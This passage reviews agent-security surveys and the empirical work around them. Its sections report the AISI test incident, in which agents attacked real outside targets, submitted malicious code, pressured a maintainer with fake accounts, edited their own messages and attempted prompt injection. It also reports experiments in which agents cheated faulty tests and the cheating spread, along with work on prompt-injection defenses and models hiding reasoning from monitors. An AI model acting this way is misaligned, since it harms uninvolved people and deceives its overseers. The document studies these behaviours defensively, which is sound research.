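Four of the six areas (reward design, oversight, interpretability and shutdown) deal largely with what a model has learned to pursue. Security surveys start with attackers instead. Shahriar and colleagues treat threats as vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit, and for them a threat model specifies who the adversary is, what they want, what they can access and what the system trusts. This works well for a poisoned invoice, but if the assistant marks unpaid invoices as paid because its training rewarded that, there is no adversary to describe.

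Shahriar and colleagues found no entry point for 12 of the 86 threat papers, and the same difficulty may explain some of these cases. A paper on reward hacking would fall into this group because the behavior comes from the agent's own training. None of their ten defense strategies covers training the acting model, so a developer won't find one for correcting a faulty reward.

Kim and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's access, which also leaves no place for harm that happens without an attacker. The schemes by Gan and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues do cover such harm, but mainly mistakes such as hallucination.

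A mistake and a learned aim can call for different defenses. An assistant that invents an account number by mistake has no reason to hide the error from a filter, but one that has learned to mark invoices as paid gains from getting past the filter, and may learn to do so if training rewards it. Casper and Mindermann warn that models may learn to disguise their written reasoning if developers train them against a monitor that reads it.

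### An agent that attacked outsiders

In July 2026, agents being tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. According to Shivam's *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, AISI ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven frontier models, each acting as an agent on a network built to mimic a real one. The agents had live internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit cyber misuse.

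In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real targets on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted against real targets in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The remaining run was one of 79 with the other six models.

In the most serious case, the agent failed at its assigned task of retrieving a protected piece of data. It then submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly called out the activity, the agent edited its own earlier messages. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

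In another part of the incident, an agent attempted prompt injection itself, trying to plant malicious instructions for other AI systems to read. Surveys normally describe prompt injection as something outsiders do to an agent.

AISI then investigated why Mythos 5 had done this by recreating the evaluation as a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would be harmful. Some versions of the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this didn't lower the attack rate.

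The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behavior in models from other companies, though it was most prominent in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

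Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Every replay began partway through a run that had ended in an attack, so the 83% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 attacks in general. The 21% from the original test is a closer estimate, but those runs had internet access on and safeguards off.

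### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a less visible kind of harm in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

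In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, usually with each one labeled accepted or rejected. What they saw there made a large difference:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
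| A teammate's cheat in the record, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The 33% result is the clearest case of harm without an attacker, because nobody had planted a cheat. Vaid traced most of it to one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

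An accepted cheat could spread the behavior by signaling that cheating is allowed or by showing other agents how to do it. The experiments support both explanations. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw cheats also cheated, even though the reviewer had approved only one of the 172 cheats.

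The effect also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty from the start. The 70% fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes. Handing work to a new agent may therefore reduce the carryover.

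Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation between models. The setting was narrow, since every task was a programming problem with one faulty test and most experiments began with a planted cheat.

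The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a less controlled study in which Google DeepMind researchers saw something similar. The researchers asked 100 agents to solve mathematical conjectures. Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat the test and shared it through a common library. Others audited the false proofs and warned their peers.

### Which category would have pointed to a remedy

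The schemes do better on these cases than their definitions of a threat suggest. The table shows the most promising category in each.

| Scheme | Mythos 5's attack | Spread of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Training time, inference time or system level | System level: restrict internet access | Training time: train models to report faulty tests |
| Yu and colleagues | Tools: find unsafe sequences of calls | Other agents: collaborative defense |
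| Kim and colleagues | Access control, monitoring | Output guardrails |
| Chu | Sandboxing, long-term behavioral monitoring | Collusion detection |
| Dantas and colleagues | Enforcement: a rule on permitted targets | Enforcement, if someone can state the rule precisely |

AISI responded to the Mythos 5 incident mostly with system-level changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how AISI designs evaluations and their environments. Kim and colleagues' table has rows for the first two but not the third. A developer could have found useful protections in the table without first deciding whether the threat came from an outsider or from the model.

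The scheme by Dantas and colleagues also fits this case well, because the limit is easy to write as a formal rule. If $S$ is the set of machines in the test, the agent may act on a target $m$ only if it belongs to $S$:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{act}_m \Rightarrow m \in S\big)$$

The rule would have to distinguish reading from acting, since AISI wanted agents to download tools from the internet. It would let an agent download a program but not submit code to an outside project.

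A restriction of this kind doesn't change what the model attempts, and it is harder to apply outside a test. An email assistant has to contact suppliers, so its developer can't cut it off from the outside world. If the assistant learned to threaten suppliers who refused a refund, a rule about permitted recipients would let the threats through. AISI investigated alignment separately because people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision. For alignment, developers need methods for training and evaluating the model's behavior, which the table by Kim and colleagues mostly lacks.

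For the spread of cheating, Yu and colleagues' category for other agents is the most useful. It includes collaborative defenses, in which agents pool information, and Vaid tested a similar defense. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. In teams, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record contained an accepted cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating.

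The evidence for the other half of the category, topological defense, is weaker. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. The DeepMind researchers also warn that depriving agents of legitimate channels may lead them to create unmonitored ones.

Output guardrails would have caught the cheating but not stopped it from spreading. The AI reviewer rejected nearly all of the cheating work, yet a third of the agents that saw it then cheated. Removing rejected work from the record might work better, since only 4% of agents cheated when the record contained honest work alone. Even that might not be enough, because honest failures can also encourage cheating. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none when the record was empty.

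Chu's suggestion, collusion detection, fits the least well because it looks for agents that coordinate in secret, while these agents worked in the open and copied what they saw. The survey's open-ended class covers harm without a payload, but the survey lists no defense against open-ended threats between agents.

### Security scope and the broader surveys

Security surveys can reasonably leave out alignment because it is outside their scope. Shahriar and colleagues cover what agents can do for security, how attackers can target them and how to stop those attacks, and a faulty reward doesn't fall under any of these topics. This is a fair defense of the omission, but a weaker defense of calling the survey "holistic", as they do. They compare their survey with eight others on coverage of applications, threats, defenses and benchmarks. Only theirs gets full marks in all four columns, though a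 column for alignment would have changed the comparison.

Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) take a wider view of risk in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, tracing it to an agent's growing autonomy instead of to an attacker. They describe five levels of autonomy, from scripted chatbots to fully autonomous agents. At the fourth level, an agent can reflect on its past behavior and change its strategy, which makes strategic reward hacking possible. At the fifth, they warn of "pseudo-alignment", where an agent appears to cooperate but has different aims. Two of the six rows in their comparison of AI systems deal with an agent's goals.

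The five kinds of defense that Su and colleagues highlight don't match this range of risks. The defenses are cleaning inputs, managing memory, structuring tool calls, constraining decisions and having the agent reflect on its own behavior. The first three mainly protect parts of the agent from bad data or misuse, and only the last two directly address what the agent is trying to achieve. Su and colleagues also call for scalable oversight, but as something that future agents will need.

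The AISI experiments are a reason for caution about reflection. Mythos 5 could often identify that an attack would harm real people and then carry it out anyway. Having an agent check whether an action is harmful does little good if the result doesn't affect what it does.

Su and colleagues also propose their own architecture, which builds on constrained Markov decision processes. In the standard form, an agent chooses a policy $\pi$ (a rule for selecting actions) that earns as much reward as possible while keeping the expected cost below a limit:

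$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ the cost and $d$ the limit. For the email assistant, each invoice paid could earn a reward and each unapproved payment could have a cost of 1. If $d$ is 0.01, the assistant may make an average of one unapproved payment per hundred runs. Separating cost from reward makes the safety requirement explicit, but people still have to define the cost correctly, because an assistant that has learned to fake approvals would keep its measured cost at zero.

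*Towards safe and trustworthy agentic AI* (Gohil, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is even broader. It covers safety, alignment, evaluation, privacy and sustainability, and compares benchmarks of agents' behavior. However, its taxonomy classifies agents rather than safety methods. The four dimensions are autonomy, cognitive capability, modality (such as text or images) and interaction with the environment. A developer could use the taxonomy to describe the email assistant but not to choose a protection for it. The paper lists strategies for robust alignment as a direction for future research, along with cooperative AI and safe exploration in simulations.

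## Whether a category tells you how well a defense works

A developer who finds a defense listed under "output guardrail" knows roughly what it does, but not how many attacks it would stop. Even a survey whose categories have no gaps or overlaps might not include this information. *The Same Zero*, an October 2026 paper by Yajie Yin, proposes categories meant to help provide it. The paper sorts defenses by what their verdicts depend on and predicts that a defense will fail when what it depends on fails.

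### What a verdict rests on

The levels come from *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), which first used them for checks on language models' reasoning. The level depends on who supplies the condition to check, what a pass guarantees, and how widely the guarantee applies.

| Level | Basis of the verdict | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A language model's own judgment or expectation | Nothing | A prompt telling the model to ignore commands in emails |
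| 1 | Fixed rules written by a designer | The rule matched | Keyword filter, list of permitted tools |
| 2 | Evidence independent of the model | The items checked are correct | Llama Guard, a trained classifier |
| 3 | A procedure that provably covers every case of one property | The property holds under stated conditions | FIDES, CaMeL, sandboxes |
| 4 | A proof system for a whole domain | All properties written into the system hold | Formal verification of smart contracts |
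| 5 | None possible | Any property at all | None |

The largest step is from level 2 to level 3, which requires a procedure that covers every case. A filter that blocks a hundred known attacks may miss the next one, so testing more attacks gives a developer more confidence in the filter but doesn't bring it to level 3. Even a level 3 guarantee is narrow. For example, FIDES can guarantee that untrusted data doesn't choose a payment's recipient, but not that the payment is wise.

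Defenses that other surveys group under one mechanism can fall at different levels. Guardrails, for example, are at level 0 when a language model judges an action, at level 1 when they apply written rules, and at level 2 in the case of Llama Guard. Readers can therefore infer little about what a verdict guarantees from the label "guardrail" alone.

Some of the placements are debatable. Yin argues that a second language model isn't independent evidence, because it may make the same kinds of errors as the first. Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned on labeled examples, but those examples don't show whether it has classified a new email correctly, so it arguably belongs below level 2.

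### Blind raters and ten predictions

To test whether others would assign the same levels, Yin gave raters the rules and a description of how each defense works. All the raters were language models from the same family. The two most recent agreed on 20 of 22 defenses, with a kappa of 0.88. Under earlier versions of the rules, Yin's ratings matched the models' on only 50–61% of 28 items. The high agreement shows that similar models can apply the rules consistently, but the levels could still be wrong.

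Yin also wrote 16 prediction cards before consulting the results. Each card gave a defense's level, its expected behavior and the kind of attack most likely to defeat it. *The Same Zero* reports on 12 of the cards. It counts ten predictions of behavior, all correct, and two corrections to the levels:

- Yin expected Progent to be at level 1, because developers write its permission rules. But a solver also checks each change to the rules and requires approval for any that would expand the agent's permissions. Yin kept the rules at level 1 and put this guarantee at level 3.
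- Yin expected RARR, which checks text against sources, to be at level 2. But a language model decides whether the sources support the text, so Yin moved it to level 0.

If the two corrections count as misses, the score is ten out of 12, with four cards unreported.

This is weak evidence that the levels predict how defenses behave. Six of the ten successes come from a single paper on a defense called PPMF and its alternatives. Its results were already public, so readers have to trust that Yin hadn't seen them. The other four rest on evidence from abstracts. Some predictions were also safe bets, such as that strong attacks would sometimes get past a defense that relies on a model's judgment. If each prediction had a 90% chance of coming true anyway, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of ten successes would be

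$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

Nobody made competing predictions from another taxonomy, so it's unclear whether the levels did better than ordinary knowledge of the mechanisms would have.

The PPMF result illustrates the idea well. PPMF decides whether to allow an action by checking the platform's records of where each memory came from and what the user confirmed. No attacks succeeded when the records were intact, but 8.8% succeeded when a tenth of the confirmations were false. Yin also made five predictions before running a test of only 16 cases, and all five held. Making the predictions first makes these results better evidence, although Yin had also built the defenses.

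### Two defenses with the same score

*The Same Zero* gets its title from an experiment with two pairs of defenses. One pair combined a prompt warning with a keyword filter. The other combined a gate, which required a recorded confirmation for risky actions, with a sandbox that limited what those actions could do. Yin tested both pairs on scenarios written for the experiment and on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

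| Test | Result | No defense | Prompt and filter | Gate and sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin's scenarios | Attacks that succeeded | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Yin's scenarios | Harmless tasks completed | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AgentDojo banking | Attacks that succeeded | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo banking | User tasks completed | 86.6% | 87.7% | 79.7% |

In Yin's scenarios, the gate and the warning both prevented the attacker's action every time, but in different ways. With the gate, the model still proposed the action in about half the cases, and the gate blocked it. With the warning, the result depended on the model not attempting the action, which could change with a different model or a better attack.

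A score of zero also has a statistical limit. Each pair faced 360 attacks. Even if these were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/360} \approx 0.8\%$$

at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't choose at random, so the risk could be higher.

The AgentDojo results show why a higher level doesn't always mean better protection. The gate used a list of six known bank accounts, which worked for most of the banking tasks. But it blocked one legitimate task, which was to pay a new landlord whose account wasn't on the list. An email assistant would have the same problem with every new supplier. On AgentDojo's travel, office and Slack tasks, the gate and sandbox made no significant difference to attack success.

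A defense at level 0 can also work well. *INFUSE* (2026) reports on 19 models and 41,824 attack runs in long tasks. Of the defenses it evaluates, strengthening the model's instructions was the most effective single measure, though its effect on ordinary work varied between models. The levels describe the kind of assurance a defense offers, so developers still need tests to learn how much protection it provides.

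### Measuring which layer stopped an attack

The usual test result is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal. When an attack fails, this rate doesn't show whether the model recognized the attack or the scaffold blocked it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) separated these outcomes by recording everything that passed between the scaffold and the model.

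The main experiment paired three scaffolds (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) with five models from Chinese developers. Each of the 15 pairs faced three kinds of attack, 20 times each, for a total of 900 runs. The attacks came from another agent that had permission to send tasks.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
| The model began the attack, then stopped on its own | 124 | 13.8% |
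| The model went along, but the scaffold blocked the attack | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0% |

The 9.1% understates the scaffolds' contribution, because a scaffold could block only the attacks that the model carried through. There were 325 of these, and the scaffolds stopped 82, or about a quarter. The success rate is therefore the product of two failures:

$$\frac{325}{900} \times \frac{243}{325} \approx 36.1\% \times 74.8\% \approx 27.0\%$$

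The breakdown also explains differences that the success rate alone doesn't show. Models refused less often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code (35% versus 46%), yet fewer attacks succeeded in OpenClaw (24% versus 45%). One model in OpenClaw went along with every attack of one kind, but none succeeded. But a block didn't always end an attack, because models often tried another way to get the same result.

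Attacks succeeded least often against Hermes, at 12%, and Han traced much of this to a warning that Hermes adds to messages from other agents. Replacing the warning with a neutral note raised the attack success rate from 0% to 60% for one model and one kind of attack. Adding similar warnings to tool descriptions and memories lowered the rates from 95% for tool descriptions and 35% for memories to zero. Information added at the entry point changed what the model recognized, while Chu's non-transferability theorem assumes that layers don't affect each other in this way. Each condition had only 20 runs. Han also chose a combination in which the scaffolds had differed widely, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

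An AI judge classified each run twice. The two verdicts agreed in 89.6% of runs, and a person settled the rest. On a sample of 90 runs that people had also classified, the judge was right about 94% of the time. The classification seems reliable, but the 27% isn't an estimate of everyday risk, because Han designed the attacks to produce all four outcomes and gave the attacking agent access without tiered permissions.

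### Scores that can't be compared

Developers would need many tests like this to learn whether one category generally outperforms another. Most existing results can't be combined for that purpose. Shahriar and colleagues found 124 benchmarks and datasets in the papers on threats to agents, and 93 of them appeared in only one paper. Of the other 31, only four were built specifically for agent security.

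Papers also define success differently. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, the attack success rate is as high as 85.7% at an intermediate stage but 16.7% for completed attacks. The WASP paper calls this "security by incompetence", because many agents start following the attacker's instructions but fail to complete them. A more capable agent could therefore be less safe with the same defense. Two papers report the same average success rate, 84.30%, but measure different events in different settings.

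Papers report even less often whether a defense interferes with the agent's normal work. Of the 66 threat papers whose headline result is a success rate or similar score, only 19 also measured how well the agent did that work under attack. Without that measurement, it is hard to distinguish a good defense from one that blocks everything.

Shahriar and colleagues rate the severity of problems with their ten defense strategies in four areas: scalability, robustness, overhead and coverage. No strategy is rated low in all four. The ratings are judgments about whole categories, and the researchers warn that overhead measurements from different papers can't be used to rank systems. Their map matching defenses to attacks counts papers and doesn't show which defenses work.

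*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies to examine how mature the evidence is, and looked more closely at 22 that attacked agents and had released code, data or other materials. Seven of the 22 tested a defense, and 16 tested only single agents. The researchers point out that these numbers don't describe the whole field. Studies had to include an attack to be among the 22, so many papers that mainly propose defenses would be left out.

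They recommend separating three kinds of attack success. If a hidden command changes the email assistant's answer, the attacker has influenced the model. If the assistant then plans a payment, the attacker has redirected the agent. The attack has affected the outside world only if the money leaves the account. A filter could do well on the first measure and a payment gate on the third, but those results wouldn't show which defense is better.

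Even architectures don't have a fixed security ranking. Baek and colleagues describe one study in which agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable to tampered messages, and another in which chains leaked relatively little private data. Both results can be right because the studies used different attacks and measured different harms.

Categories can still help researchers decide what to test. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, including properties of the user's task and the surrounding system. It uses these categories to find gaps in nine benchmarks and generate new cases, some of which exposed successful attacks that the original cases had missed. New cases should also include attackers who adapt to the defense. One study cited by Shahriar and colleagues tested eight defenses this way and got past all of them.

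### Can training prevent harmful actions?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, make the stronger claim that a whole category of defense, training a model to refuse bad content, is the wrong kind of method for preventing bad actions. A defamatory email is harmful because of its text, so a model can learn to recognize it. An order to pay €900 may be what the user wanted or the result of a hidden command, and the text of the order is the same in both cases.

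They define a safe action $a$ by three conditions:

$$S^*(a) = C(a) \land R(a) \land B(a)$$

$C$ means that the action accomplishes what the user intended, $R$ means that it stays within the authority the user granted, and $B$ means that no attacker controls it. A test that records only whether the model refused can't measure $R$. It would give the same score to an assistant that opens one email and to one that requests access to the whole mailbox for the same job.

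Li and Zhao infer from this that safety training can make a model less safe. They also infer that training on inputs and outputs can't produce safe actions, because the user's intent and the limits of the agent's authority aren't in the model's input. They conclude that a mechanism outside the model should restrict each action to the access its task requires.

Their main evidence comes from their earlier paper, *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), which tested small models trained to resist prompt injection. With Llama 3 8B, 97% of first actions on harmless tasks were valid without this training, compared with 23% after training with StruQ and 53% with SecAlign. Many agents recovered on later steps, so the share of tasks completed fell less, from 87% to 80% with StruQ and 64% with SecAlign. With Mistral 7B, SecAlign reduced task completion from 51% to 1%.

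These results support the claim that training can do harm, but not that it always does. Meta SecAlign, Meta's version of SecAlign, completed 86% of tasks, one percentage point below the comparison model without this training. The evidence that training weakened security is also less clear. Li and Zhao counted only refusals as successful detection, but StruQ trains a model to ignore a hidden command and continue with the user's task. Li and Zhao criticize this kind of scoring in a later paper.

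The claim about missing information depends on how developers build the agent. A user can write "don't pay new accounts without asking me", and the scaffold can mark which text came from outside. Li and Zhao object that marking untrusted input requires someone to identify the malicious content in advance. But the warnings in Han's experiment depended only on the channel a message came through, and they greatly improved recognition. Such warnings can't give a model all the information about its authority, but they can supply some of what is missing.

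There is also direct evidence that training helps against some attacks. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) reports a method that trains a model on varied examples and teaches it to reason about each instruction. With this method, Llama 3 8B resisted 94.9% of direct injections on average, up from 18.8%. The test didn't involve agents working over many steps, where Li and Zhao saw the largest losses.

The argument for keeping training as one layer is that outside controls also have gaps. They can miss a threat in an email to a permitted recipient, for example. Li and Zhao accept that the model itself may have to prevent some harms of this kind, and they list how to specify authority for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. If training leads a model to attempt fewer harmful actions, fewer will get through the gaps in the outside controls.

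An experiment could test this by running ordinary and specially trained versions of the same current model, each with and without outside controls. All four setups would face the same long tasks and adaptive attackers, and the researchers would score $C$, $R$ and $B$ separately. The training would be worth keeping as a layer if, under the same controls, the trained model caused less harm than the ordinary one and completed about as many tasks. If it caused as much harm or completed far fewer tasks, developers would do better to drop that training and rely on the controls.

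A second experiment could test whether a model can learn to respect authority. Researchers would give it pairs of cases with the same invoice and possible payment, but the user would have approved the recipient in only one of them. The wording and tasks would differ from those in training. If the model reliably paid only in the approved cases, that would be evidence against the claim that training can teach only surface patterns. If it failed even when the approval was stated plainly, missing information would not be the only problem.
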